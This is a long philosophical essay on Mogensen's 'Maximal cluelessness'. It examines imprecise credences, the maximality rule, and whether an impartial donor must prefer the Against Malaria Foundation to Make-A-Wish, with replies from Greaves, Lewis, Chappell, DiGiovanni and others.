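# Maximal cluelessness: Mogensen's argument from imprecise credences to incomparable options

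## Cluelessness, imprecise credences and the maximality rule

In *Maximal cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) argues that someone who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, over giving to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The argument combines deep uncertainty about the long-run effects of our actions with the maximality rule, a permissive rule for choosing under such uncertainty. Mogensen claims only that the rule is plausible enough that we cannot dismiss it, not that it is correct.

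The conclusion is awkward for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can and would normally find this choice of charity easy. Mogensen is inclined to think that their usual rankings are true, but he cannot find a decision theory that supports them while taking the long run seriously and not playing down how little we know. He does not claim much originality. The paper, published in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021, belongs to a literature on *cluelessness*, which means not knowing which of two acts has the better total consequences because their long-run effects are both important and inscrutable. James Lenman posed the problem in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), and Hilary Greaves divided it in two in *Cluelessness* (2016).

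### Lenman's problem

If consequences matter to what we should do, then presumably all of them matter, including the ones we cannot foresee. Mogensen illustrates this with a story told by the priest Max Tremmel. Johann Kühberger, Tremmel's predecessor as Kapellmeister of the cathedral in Passau, had told him that as a boy he saved Adolf Hitler, then also a boy, from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, a rescue that anyone would have praised at the time led to millions of deaths. So did the decision of Kühberger's parents to conceive him, and every earlier event without which they would not have met.

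Greaves gives the example of an ordinary act, stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both people are in slightly different places at slightly different times, and they delay or advance other people's journeys by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child then grows up, does different things and has different descendants, and the benefit of helping the lady cross is tiny compared with these effects.

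Lenman turned these facts against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out his argument roughly as follows. The foreseeable consequences of most morally significant acts are a tiny fraction of their actual consequences. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether such an act is right. That would hold even for Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, which had an enormous effect on who would later exist. But we can tell that Hitler acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false. Mogensen takes up the problem but doesn't use it to argue against consequentialism. As Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, and anyone who gives money away to do good has the problem whatever their moral theory.

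The effects of an act need not fade with time like the furthest ripples on a pond, to use J. J. C. Smart's comparison. In the old lady's case, the number of people whose existence depends on the delay grows from one generation to the next. Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects won't cancel out either. Suppose that each effect adds or subtracts one unit of value with equal probability. The expected distance of the total from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 80 after ten thousand effects to about 800 after a million. Some cancelling is all but certain, but not nearly enough to make the long-run effects negligible. Unless we count events for less merely because they come later, differences in value between our acts will lie almost entirely in the long run. Mogensen calls this claim long-termism about value.

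### Simple and complex cluelessness

Nobody ever knows for sure how things will turn out, and we usually cope by weighing probabilities. The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves argues that for the old lady's case the move to expected value is a complete answer. Perhaps helping her will lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But for every story in which it does, there is an exactly parallel and equally plausible story in which leaving her on the kerb does. Suppose that one act would lead to an effect worth v₁ and the other to an effect worth v₂, or else the other way round, and give each possibility the same probability c. The contribution to the difference in expected value is then

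c(v₁ − v₂) + c(v₂ − v₁) = 0.

The unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation, though almost certainly not in fact, so the choice depends on the foreseeable good of the crossing.

The reasoning relies on a principle of indifference: where we have no more reason to believe one thing than another, we should think them equally probable. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that each book has a cover of a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into red and not red, red gets a probability of one half. If you divide them into n colours, red gets 1/n. Greaves accepts this but thinks it shows only that the true principle is restricted. Medical trials, for instance, start from "flat" prior probabilities, and a person who refused all reasoning of this sort would have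 no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is less hopeful that the principle can be defended but holds that practical rationality requires it. Greaves seems plainly right about the old lady, at least. Someone who was 90 per cent confident that the dictator would follow from helping her, while admitting to having no reason for that confidence, would be making a mistake.

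Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*. *Complex cluelessness*, in her terms, arises when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would systematically tend to be much better than those of another, some reasons to think the reverse, and no clear way of weighing them against each other. Her main example is saving children from malaria, which changes the size of the future population and may well affect other people far more than it benefits the children themselves. If the population grows as a result, there are reasonable arguments that this would be bad and reasonable arguments that it would be good, but they do not mirror each other. The case for thinking the world overpopulated has no exact counterpart on the other side, unlike the thought that moving your hand to the left might set off a hurricane in Bangladesh, which is matched by the thought that keeping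 your hand still might do so. And nobody believes that two contrary claims deserve equal credence whenever the arguments about them are inconclusive.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a short discussion note, argues that the division fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Burch-Brown (2014) gives another reply to Lenman, a statistical one, in *Clues for consequentialists*. She argues that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that we have good reason to adopt strategies based on them. How far this helps in a complex case depends on whether anyone can tell which patterns do better over centuries, which is the point in dispute.

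Greaves herself raises the doubt that choosing a degree course or a job, or deciding whether to give up caffeine, has the same structure as the malaria case, yet most people do not find such choices paralysing. Would-be donors may be too easily disturbed, or the structure may not explain what disturbs them. This matters more for Greaves, who wants to explain the feeling, than for Mogensen, who needs only the claim that the evidence is too poor to support exact probabilities.

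### The Naïve Response

On the view that Mogensen labels the *Naïve Response*, cluelessness is just our inability to know which outcome will follow from which act, and the standard theory of rational choice already deals with that. We would treat a complex case like any other gamble, assigning each possibility a probability and each outcome a value, then choosing the act with the highest expected value.

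Mogensen objects to the first of these steps. He borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, where uncertainty is ignorance so deep that the evidence does not warrant precise probabilities. For example, it is hard to say what in the evidence favours 0.48 over 0.45 or 0.55 as the probability that handing out bed nets raises the population and that the rise is on balance for the worse. When the long-run stakes are huge, the choice between those figures may settle which act comes out ahead, and the Naïve Response would then give a definite recommendation based on a probability nobody could justify.

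A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose you know that one coin is fair and have seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, but you know nothing about a second coin. Someone who insists on precise probabilities will probably give heads 0.5 in both cases, for the first coin because of the evidence and for the second because there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an alternative on which your credence, or degree of belief, is exactly 0.5 for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second. James Joyce defends a view of this kind in a passage quoted in Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2010). He argues that we should not assign precise probabilities when the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, and that the spread of values left open should reflect how indefinite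 the evidence is. Elga disagrees, and Greaves allows that the defenders of precision may be right. Mogensen finds imprecision the more plausible response to the kind of evidence we have about the far future.

### The representor and the maximality rule

On the imprecise view, a set of probability functions represents the agent's beliefs. Bas van Fraassen named this set the *representor*. One can picture it as a committee whose members each have an exact opinion about everything. Writing R for the representor, the agent's credence in a proposition X is the set of all the values that its members give to X:

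C(X) = {p(X) : p ∈ R}.

If these probabilities run from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent has an *imprecise credence* of [0.4, 0.6]. She has no exact credence within that range, not even one she is unable to identify.

Each function p gives each act A its own expected value, EV_p(A), so the instruction to maximise expected value no longer settles anything when the functions disagree. When they all agree, it seems clear what to do: if A has the higher expected value on every one of them, the agent should prefer A. The *maximality rule* makes such agreement necessary for a preference as well as sufficient:

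A ≻ B if and only if EV_p(A) > EV_p(B) for every p ∈ R.

"A ≻ B" means that the agent prefers A to B. She may choose any act as long as she prefers no alternative to it. If the representor has only one member, the rule is the same as maximising expected value. The rule predates Mogensen. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares it with several rivals and describes them all as well known. Greaves also discusses it, but calls it the "liberal criterion", which can be confusing because Mogensen uses "liberal rule" for one of the rivals.

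Mogensen similarly defines the agent as indifferent between A and B if and only if their expected values are equal on every function in R. These definitions leave many pairs of acts *incomparable*, meaning that she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

### Incomparability and ties

Suppose the agent's credence in X is [0.4, 0.6], and she is offered a bet that wins her 10 if X is true and loses her 10 if it is false. For a function that gives X probability p, the bet's expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which ranges from −2 to +2 across the representor. Doing nothing has a value of 0 on every function. The bet is therefore better than doing nothing on some functions and worse on others, so the maximality rule permits either. Now suppose the bet also pays a bonus whether or not X is true.

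| Act | Expected value at p = 0.4 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.6 | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bet | −2 | 0 | 2 | Incomparable |
| The bet plus a sure 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | Incomparable |
| The bet plus a sure 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Preferred |

A bonus of exactly 2 would not be enough, because at p = 0.4 the bet would then be worth 0, no more than doing nothing.

If the agent's credence in X were exactly 0.5, the bet would be worth exactly 0 and so tied with declining it, and a bonus of a penny would give her reason to take it. A penny does not have this effect when the options are incomparable. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe preferential gaps that are "insensitive to mild sweetening", a feature that Joseph Raz called the mark of incommensurability. In their example, someone cannot decide between becoming a lawyer,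 which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling, and an extra dollar on the lawyer's salary need not settle the question.

The agent prefers the bet plus 1 to the plain bet because it is better by 1 on every function. The two ranges, −1 to 3 and −2 to 2, overlap, so comparing only the ranges would miss this preference. That is why the rule compares acts one function at a time. She still has no preference between either bet and doing nothing. If the plain bet and doing nothing were tied, she would prefer the bet plus 1 to doing nothing, so they are not tied.

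Greaves complains that maximality seems to put a clueless agent in the position of Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not choose between two equally good options. Under the rule, all the agent's options are permissible, so the agent should pick one arbitrarily and feel no discomfort. The cases differ, though, because an extra wisp of hay would have given the ass a reason to choose, while a clueless agent may still have no preference after one option is improved considerably. It is less clear whether this difference explains the discomfort Greaves has in mind.

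The required bonus depends on both the stakes and the spread of the probabilities. If the agent stands to gain or lose an amount S, and her credence in X runs from 0.5 − w to 0.5 + w, the expected value of the bet runs from −2wS to +2wS. She will prefer the bet to doing nothing only if it comes with a sure bonus greater than 2wS. In the example, S is 10 and w is 0.1, so the threshold is 2. If w is only one in a million but ten billion lives are at stake, the threshold is 20,000 lives, and adding the certainty of saving one child to the bet would leave the two options incomparable.

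## The argument about two charities, premise by premise

On the usual reckoning, AMF is clearly a better choice than Make-A-Wish. A wish costs about $7,500 on average. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that AMF saved the life of a child under five for about $4,480, so the money for an average wish would save about 1.67 young children. One far more expensive wish let Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia, play Batman's sidekick for a day in San Francisco, where thousands of people lined the streets to cheer him. The event cost the city about $105,000, which two philanthropists covered, and the same money would have saved about 23 children.

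The philosopher Peter Singer concedes that such stories are heart-warming, but he thinks effective altruists know that saving a life is better than granting a wish. Mogensen replies that this is true only if all else is equal. Saving the child could still be worse overall if its indirect effects are bad enough. He doesn't number his premises, but there are four of them:

1. On any reasonable probability function, possible outcomes in the long run account for almost all the difference in expected value between the two donations.
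2. The evidence about those outcomes is so incomplete and conflicting that a rational agent will have imprecise credences about them.
3. Her credences will spread widely enough that Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value on at least one function in her representor.
4. We cannot rule out the maximality rule, on which she prefers AMF only if it has the higher expected value on every function.

If the first three premises are true, an agent who cares only about the impartial good and obeys the maximality rule will not prefer AMF, and she need not prefer Make-A-Wish either. Because the rule may be wrong, the conclusion is only that, for all we know, a rational and impartial donor need not prefer AMF. The abstract of the version published in 2021 states this conclusion in almost the same words as the working paper.

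### How small a change in extinction risk would matter

Long-run effects can dominate an act's actual value without dominating its expected value, as in the old lady's case. So Mogensen needs gifts to AMF to have systematic effects that could change the probability of something enormous, not just consequences that go on for a very long time. His main example is human extinction.

Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that, on a conservative projection of the future population, reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumes that the value of the future is the total welfare in it. One millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so the estimate implies that about 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake.

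Mogensen does not set this number against the price of a wish, but doing so illustrates the scale of the problem. Let Δ be the change in the probability of extinction that results from giving $7,500 to AMF instead of Make-A-Wish. If we ignore the value of the wish and all other effects, the advantage of AMF, measured in lives, is

1.67 − 10¹⁶ × Δ.

The advantage disappears when Δ is 1.67 × 10⁻¹⁶.

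| Change in the probability of extinction (Δ) | Expected future lives gained or lost | Advantage of AMF, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| −10⁻¹⁵ | +10 | 11.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 1.67 × 10⁻¹⁶ | −1.67 | 0 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | −10 | −8.33 |

The 1.67 children correspond to the sure bonus in the earlier bet example. If the agent's representor includes both the first and last rows of the table, the bonus is too small to make the two donations comparable.

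The break-even point is 10⁻¹⁶ for each child saved, so if saving a million children raised the probability of extinction by one in ten billion, the expected harm would cancel the good. Changing the inputs moves this point a long way. GiveWell also counts benefits other than young lives saved, and puts the cost of an outcome as good as saving a child at between $757 and $3,197, which would raise the break-even for the whole donation to at most 10⁻¹⁵. Bostrom's less conservative estimate gives one per cent credence to a future in which humanity spreads to the stars and minds run on computers. With the figures that Mogensen reports from it, the break-even falls to about 10⁻⁴⁰. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only for the people alive when it happens would count about eight billion lives instead of 10¹⁶, and would get a break-even of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is a million times higher than the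 original figure, but still far too small for anyone to measure.

### The evidence about population and its effects

Saving children's lives may increase or reduce the population, because parents who expect their children to live may have fewer of them. The Gates Foundation holds that saving children's lives now reduces the population. Mogensen cites four studies in which lower fertility offsets the lives saved and three in which births fall by less than one for each death averted. Counting the studies on each side won't settle the matter, because some compare countries while others use natural experiments or large samples of individuals, and each method has its own weaknesses.

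If the population does grow, the effects could be good or bad. In 2007 a British parliamentary group warned that the poorest countries would find it difficult or impossible to meet the UN's development goals at their current rates of population growth. More people also put more strain on wild animals and their habitats. But the disasters that writers predicted in the 1960s and 1970s have mostly not happened, and larger populations have historically had faster innovation. If each person is equally likely to invent something, more people will produce more inventions, and people in large populations may also learn more from each other. The economist Ester Boserup argued that overpopulation drove improvements in farming in European history.

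There is also the ethical question of how to compare populations of different sizes. If extra lives worth living are good in themselves, a larger population may be better even if the average person is worse off. Judging populations by average welfare avoids this result but has a worse implication, that adding a few lives containing only suffering can be better than adding many more lives well worth living.

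Less malaria may speed up economic growth by helping children develop, though here too the evidence conflicts. Private funding of bed nets may have political effects on local health services. These effects presumably change the risk of extinction, but it is hard to say whether they raise or lower it. Faster innovation, for example, could bring both dangerous technologies and the means of guarding against them sooner.

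In *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a discussion of the draft on the effective altruism site EA Forum, one commenter denies that the fertility studies leave us as uncertain as Mogensen suggests. The commenter may be right, but a firm answer about fertility would leave the other questions open, and the argument doesn't depend on any single question.

Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness*, objects that Mogensen understates our uncertainty, which makes it easier for sceptics to say that our credences should be less imprecise. Buhler says that Mogensen omits two things. The first is what aliens might do with the parts of space that humans would otherwise settle. The sum above treats extinction as a loss of 10¹⁶ lives, but if another civilisation would take our place, the loss could be much smaller, or could even be a gain. The second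 is considerations that nobody has thought of yet but that would change the verdict if somebody did.

### How far credences should spread

Mogensen needs a range of probabilities that extends past the break-even point on the bad side, but the range need not be wide. A representor on which AMF changes the risk of extinction by anything from −10⁻¹⁵ to +10⁻¹⁵ is extremely narrow, and it is enough for incomparability. A representor on which the change is anything from −3 × 10⁻¹² to −10⁻¹² is a thousand times wider, but AMF comes out ahead on every probability function in it. Someone with good reason to think that AMF lowers the risk, however the evidence is weighed, could therefore accept imprecise credences and the maximality rule and still prefer AMF.

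Mogensen admits that he cannot prove that a rational agent's credences must spread this far, partly because nobody has a workable theory of how imprecise our credences should be on given evidence. The simplest candidate is Roger White's *Chance Grounding Thesis*, on which your credence should cover every objective chance that your evidence leaves open. For the unfamiliar coin described earlier, that means the whole range from 0 to 1. The thesis would make Mogensen's task much easier, since our evidence hardly rules out a tiny rise in the chance of extinction.

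Joyce, though a defender of imprecise credences, gives a counterexample. A coin has a black side and a grey side, and you know nothing about its bias except that someone drew it at random from an urn in which every coin has a partner with the opposite bias. If one coin has a chance b of landing grey, its partner has a chance 1 − b. You are equally likely to have either, so the probability of grey is

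½b + ½(1 − b) = ½.

This is true for every pair, so your credence in grey should be exactly one half, even though the chance for the coin in front of you could be anything from 0 to 1. The thesis is therefore false. Joyce calls it the most extreme of a range of possible positions and offers no replacement.

Mogensen's other obstacle is that we are not always in a position to know what our evidence is, so even with the right theory, we might be unable to tell whether a given function belongs in the representor. He therefore relies on the intuition that our evidence allows a function favouring Make-A-Wish. He thinks this intuition is clear enough, and shared by enough people, to put the burden of proof on those who deny it.

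This is the least secure step in the argument, though Joyce's example weakens it less than it seems to. Your credence in grey is precise because you know how the urn was filled. Nobody has comparable knowledge about bed nets. We don't know, for example, that for each way they might raise the risk of extinction, there is an equally probable way they might lower it.

### Whether the unknown effects cancel out

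A common reply is that we should treat the unknown effects as cancelling out. If we have no idea whether they are good or bad, they give us no reason to choose either charity, so we should choose AMF because of the children it saves. Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, argues that saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, and that our ignorance of the long run does not change that value.

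*The Cluelessness Objection*, an article on utilitarianism.net, accepts such reasoning for simple cluelessness but leaves complex cases open, including that of malaria and population. Chappell also grants that complex cases are less straightforward and require judgement. A rough balance is not enough, because with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the considerations for and against must balance to within about two parts in 10¹⁶ before 1.67 children can decide which charity is better.

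Anthony DiGiovanni raises a further objection to cancelling in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (2026), where he defends a related argument that starts from all the outcomes we have failed to imagine in detail or at all. He argues that discovering a new consideration should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, and so upset any balance between them. A reader answered that we would then know which way to correct our estimates. DiGiovanni replied that the new information supports corrections in different directions, so the overall correction is unclear, but this doesn't mean that there is no correction to make.

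A more promising reply is that the long-run effects favour AMF, so they do not cancel. Chappell proposes that actions that look good in the short run are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. He regards this as common sense, though with many exceptions, and asks whether anyone really thinks a nuclear war is as likely to turn out well as badly. If the principle is strong enough to put AMF ahead on every reasonable function, Mogensen's argument fails at its weakest point.

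Chappell relies on the principle that good things tend to lead to other good things. One critic responds with the case of farmed animals. Humanity's visible effect on them is so bad that the principle alone might count in favour of our extinction, so Chappell must be treating it as one consideration among several. It would then need to outweigh the others on every probability function in the representor, and a modest tendency may not be strong enough to do that.

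### Fragile best guesses

Lewis (2021), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees with Greaves and Mogensen that there is a deep problem here, but he doesn't think it calls for imprecise credences. We can give a precise best guess and add that it is *fragile*, meaning that further thought or evidence would probably change it. Suppose you start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Your credence in heads is 0.5, and it rises to about 0.67 after one head. If you had already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, your credence would also be 0.5, but one more head would raise it only to about 0.505. Both credences of 0.5 are precise, but the first is much more fragile.

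The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a standard reply on behalf of precise credences, but adds that the difference in fragility does not explain why someone should prefer to bet on the familiar coin, since both bets have the same expected value. Lewis uses fragility to decide what to investigate. Studying which movements of your hand might cause a hurricane is hopeless, so your uncertainty about that is resilient and you can ignore it. Whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long run is very hard to answer, but an hour or a decade of work on it would probably shift your estimate. That work is a better use of time than further refining the number of deaths that bed nets prevent, because the answer matters more. Lewis thinks effective altruists have tended to work on the easier questions at the expense of the more important ones.

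In the meantime he ranks AMF above Make-A-Wish, mostly because of guesses about the long run. For example, he guesses that communities in which fewer children die tend to do better, and that the resulting growth tends to improve the future. He has little confidence in these guesses, but argues that if they are even slightly better than chance, acting on them is better than withholding judgement.

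Lewis also doubts that imprecise credences would respond properly to evidence. Suppose your representor for a coin includes every starting opinion, even one as stubborn as that of a person who has already seen 9,999 tails and one head. After a hundred heads in a row, the probability of heads on that function is still only

(1 + 100) / (10,000 + 100) = 0.01.

Functions that update more slowly give even lower figures, so the range still runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 however many heads you see. A few such functions in the representor could keep AMF and Make-A-Wish incomparable whatever anyone learned about population. Lewis shares Mogensen's intuition about the present spread of credences, but he can imagine some representors on which a month's thought would settle the question and others on which centuries of work would not. He sees no way of telling which is ours. This is a gap in the argument,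 but it is a better reason to think the theory is unfinished than to think our evidence supports a precise number.

### What forecasting shows

The best evidence for trusting precise guesses comes from forecasting. In December 2017 Lewis gave a 10 per cent probability that another EU country would schedule a referendum during the following year on leaving the EU or the euro, though he knew very little about politics in most of the 27 countries. No country did, and his Brier score, a measure of error on which 0 is perfect, was 0.02. An answer of 50 per cent on such a yes-or-no question would have scored 0.5. Across all the questions he has answered, his average is about 0.23. The typical forecaster's is about 0.32, which is still better than chance. Someone who refused to give a number would have turned down many good bets, and Lewis thinks the far future differs from these questions only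 in degree.

DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that our intuitions about total consequences track the truth. Success at short-range forecasting is some evidence that they do, but there may be biases in which hypotheses occur to us, and he thinks it unclear how to weigh these considerations against each other. Michael Dickens, a contributor to the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), objects that the same standard would rule out ordinary forecasting, since nobody has direct evidence that people who forecast well up to 2025 will also do so in 2027. He places dice, elections and the far future on a single scale of difficulty, and sees no justification for drawing a line beyond which best guesses stop being reasonable.

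Dickens is right that there is no obvious place to draw the line. Still, forecasters can check every year whether their skill has carried over from the year before. As Lewis concedes, no question about very long-run consequences has been settled yet, so nobody has been able to check whether forecasting skill carries over that far.

### Whether imprecision is only discomfort

Perhaps people adopt imprecise credences just because making up a number feels uncomfortable. Greaves has remarked on this discomfort. Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher, argues that someone with a gun to their head would have to name a number anyway, and should do it as well as they can. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose does not give you an impartial reason for your choice. He objects to precise numbers because they are arbitrary, since we have no more reason to pick one than many others.

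The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example of Elga's that illustrates the complaint. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why 0.4 would be a better estimate than 0.3 of the probability that the next object will also be toothpaste.

Chappell thinks this confuses the question of how we should settle on a credence with the question of which credence our evidence supports. The second question may have a precise answer even if we have no reliable way to find it. Defenders of precise credences can then say that we fall short of the ideal only because our ability to calculate and introspect is limited. On the imprecise view, even a perfect reasoner would lack a precise credence if her evidence were poor enough. Neither side has a decisive argument, and Mogensen's second premise depends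 on which is right. In the case of the stranger's bag, at least, it is hard to believe that more computing power would reveal the correct number.

### Whether AMF is plainly better

Chappell also rejects such arguments on the more general ground that we should be less confident that all the premises are true than that the conclusion is false. If four independent premises each have a probability of 80 per cent, the chance that all of them are true is only 41 per cent. He compares cluelessness with radical scepticism about the external world, which most philosophers reject even though they can't refute it to the sceptic's satisfaction. He adds that finding it very difficult to tell what would be best doesn't commit a person to thinking that nobody could ever form a reasonable view.

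DiGiovanni thinks we cannot simply see that one option has better total consequences than another. The comparison depends on weighing a vast number of possible effects, and an intuition about the result is only as good as our grasp of them. This point has some force in the case of the two charities. The intuition that AMF does more good may only be the intuition that saving a child is better than granting a wish, which Mogensen accepts. Chappell's example of nuclear war is more persuasive, because the intuition there does seem to be about the long run.

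Mogensen is closer to Chappell than his argument suggests. At the end of the paper, he says that, as a philosopher, he believes many things without having an adequate answer to the sceptic, and that the usual rankings of charities may be another example. He doesn't expect this to reassure people who already doubt those rankings. Buhler objects that Mogensen never justifies his inclination to believe the rankings, even though his own paper makes such beliefs look arbitrary. If AMF is better in expectation, then either at least one of the premises is false or maximality is the wrong rule. Chappell would reject the requirement that credences be imprecise, while Mogensen does not say in the paper where he thinks the mistake is.

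## Is maximality the right rule?

Mogensen's fourth premise is only that we cannot rule out the maximality rule. The rule has two main rivals, and the three rules give different results in the following case. Suppose an agent's credence in X is [0.2, 0.8], and she can choose 40 for sure, 100 if X is true, or 100 if X is false.

| Option | Expected value at p = 0.2 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 | Maximality | Liberal rule | Γ-maximin |
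|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for sure | 40 | 40 | 40 | Permitted | Forbidden | Required |
| 100 if X | 20 | 50 | 80 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 100 if not X | 80 | 50 | 20 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

Under maximality she may take any of them, because no option has a higher expected value than another on every function. The *liberal rule* permits an act only if it has the highest expected value on at least one function in the representor. It forbids the sure 40, because every function gives one bet or the other an expected value of at least 50. In a thesis on decisions under scientific uncertainty, Seamus Bradley credits this rule to Isaac Levi and calls it E-admissibility. Under *Γ-maximin* she must choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. This is the sure 40, since either bet's expected value may be as low as 20.

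### Why Mogensen keeps maximality

Mogensen concedes that maximality's main fault is that it permits the sure 40 in this example, even though the agent would never choose it under any precise credences she might settle on. In maximality's favour, it yields no preference between options where her credence functions disagree, whereas Γ-maximin makes her prefer the sure 40 to either bet. The liberal rule avoids maximality's fault by forbidding the sure 40 when both bets are available, but it permits the sure 40 against either bet alone, so pairwise preferences cannot explain its verdicts. Mogensen counts this against the rule, though it is not obviously a defect, because each bet does well exactly where the other does badly.

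He also appeals to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example. The urn holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Let b be the probability of black. Red is the better bet only if b is below 1/3, and "black or yellow" is better only if b is above 1/3. No single probability function makes both choices better, so Mogensen argues that the liberal rule excludes this common pattern while maximality permits it.

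This advantage is doubtful. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, because if an act is not best on any function, its one rival must beat it on every function. Each of Ellsberg's choices has two options, so the liberal rule permits red in one and "black or yellow" in the other, on the strength of different functions. Even requiring the agent to use the same function both times would not exclude the combination, because b = 1/3 makes both choices ties. Maximality also doesn't give the agent the preferences that people report. Γ-maximin does, since the bet on black could be worth nothing and the bet on "red or yellow" could be worth no more than a bet on red.

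But Γ-maximin demands that she treat the worst expected value of every act as the correct one. In the opening example she would have to take even a sure 21 over a bet worth anything from 20 to 80. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. The rule can also set her at odds with her later self. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of the two bets she gets. For every p, this arrangement is worth

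½(100p) + ½(100(1 − p)) = 50,

so she prefers it to the sure 40. Once the coin has landed, she will hold one particular bet that may be worth only 20, and will want to swap it for the 40. Foreseeing this, she would pay to make a binding choice before seeing the coin. Mogensen cites Brian Weatherson for reversals of this kind, and Bradley and Katie Steele for cases in which Γ-maximin requires an agent to pay to avoid free information. Maximality permits her to avoid the information in those cases but does not require it.

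### Adding a third charity

The liberal rule and maximality agree about any two options, so they agree about AMF and Make-A-Wish. They could disagree once a third charity is added. Suppose AMF does worse than Make-A-Wish on some probability function because that function makes it likely that bed nets raise the population with bad results. A charity that funds family planning would presumably do better than either on that function. Mogensen thinks this may generalise, so that for each way bed nets could do harm, some other charity tackles the harm directly. Make-A-Wish would then, like the sure 40, be best on no function, so the liberal rule would forbid it. Maximality would still permit it unless a single rival beat it on every function.

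Mogensen leaves open whether suitable charities exist, because many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or made things worse, and a family-planning charity could have bad side effects. He also points out that adding options can change what maximality permits. For example, adding a sure 45 would rule out the sure 40 but neither bet.

### Elga's two bets

Maximality and the liberal rule both have trouble with a pair of bets that Mogensen takes from Elga. An agent's credence in H is [0.1, 0.8], and she knows that someone will offer her two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses her $10 if H is true and wins her $15 if it is false. Bet B wins her $15 if H is true and loses her $10 if it is false. Together they pay $5 whatever happens. If p is the probability of H, their expected values are

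A: 15 − 25p, which runs from 12.5 down to −5;
B: 25p − 10, which runs from −7.5 up to 10.

Each bet is incomparable with declining it, so maximality permits her to decline both and give up a sure $5. Under Γ-maximin she would accept A, because she can foresee that she would then accept B to remove the risk.

Maximality forbids a plan to decline both bets, because accepting both is worth $5 more on every probability function. It permits her to decline both only when she considers them one at a time. Mogensen observes that to call her irrational for doing so, we must deny that a sequence of acts is rational whenever each act in it is. That seems a modest concession. She can decide at the start to accept both bets, and maximality permits her to keep to that decision at every step.

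DiGiovanni gives a related reply to money-pump arguments, in which someone with incomplete preferences makes a series of permissible trades and ends up worse off. These arguments assume decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational now depends only on the choices still ahead. He finds this principle much less plausible than the premise the arguments are meant to refute, which is that preferring an act on impartial grounds requires reason to expect better total consequences from it.

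### Incomparability and dominance

Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) raises a different problem for people whose lack of preference survives small improvements. His puzzle concerns incomparable goods, but a version with bets has the same structure. A fair coin decides which of two envelopes holds the bet on X and which holds the bet against X, and a sure 1 is added to the right-hand envelope. The right-hand envelope is then worth 51 on every credence function, and the left-hand one is worth 50. Yet the agent knows that if she looked inside, she would have no preference, whichever envelope held which bet.

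*Prospectism* requires her to go by the probabilities of the possible prizes and take the right-hand envelope. According to a review of Hare's book *The Limits of Kindness*, *Deferentialism* allows her to defer to her better-informed self and take either. Hare defends Prospectism, but Doody (2019) objects in *Parity, prospects, and predominance* that it can require choosing an option that is no better than the alternatives and might be worse. Maximality gives the same verdict as Prospectism about the envelopes, so anyone who finds deference compelling has a reason to doubt maximality.

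Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, develop a similar puzzle into an argument against incomparable outcomes. It uses four main principles:

- *Negative Dominance*: if no possible outcome of lottery L₁ is at least as good as any possible outcome of lottery L₂, then L₁ is not better than L₂.
- *Personal Good*: suppose each possible person is as likely to exist under L₁ as under L₂. If, for every person and every life l, L₁ gives that person at least as high a probability of a life at least as good as l, then L₁ is at least as good as L₂. If the probability is also strictly higher for some person and some l, then L₁ is better.
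- *Incomparability Transmission*: if two outcomes differ only in that one person has life a in one and life b in the other, and a and b are incomparable for that person, then the outcomes are incomparable overall.
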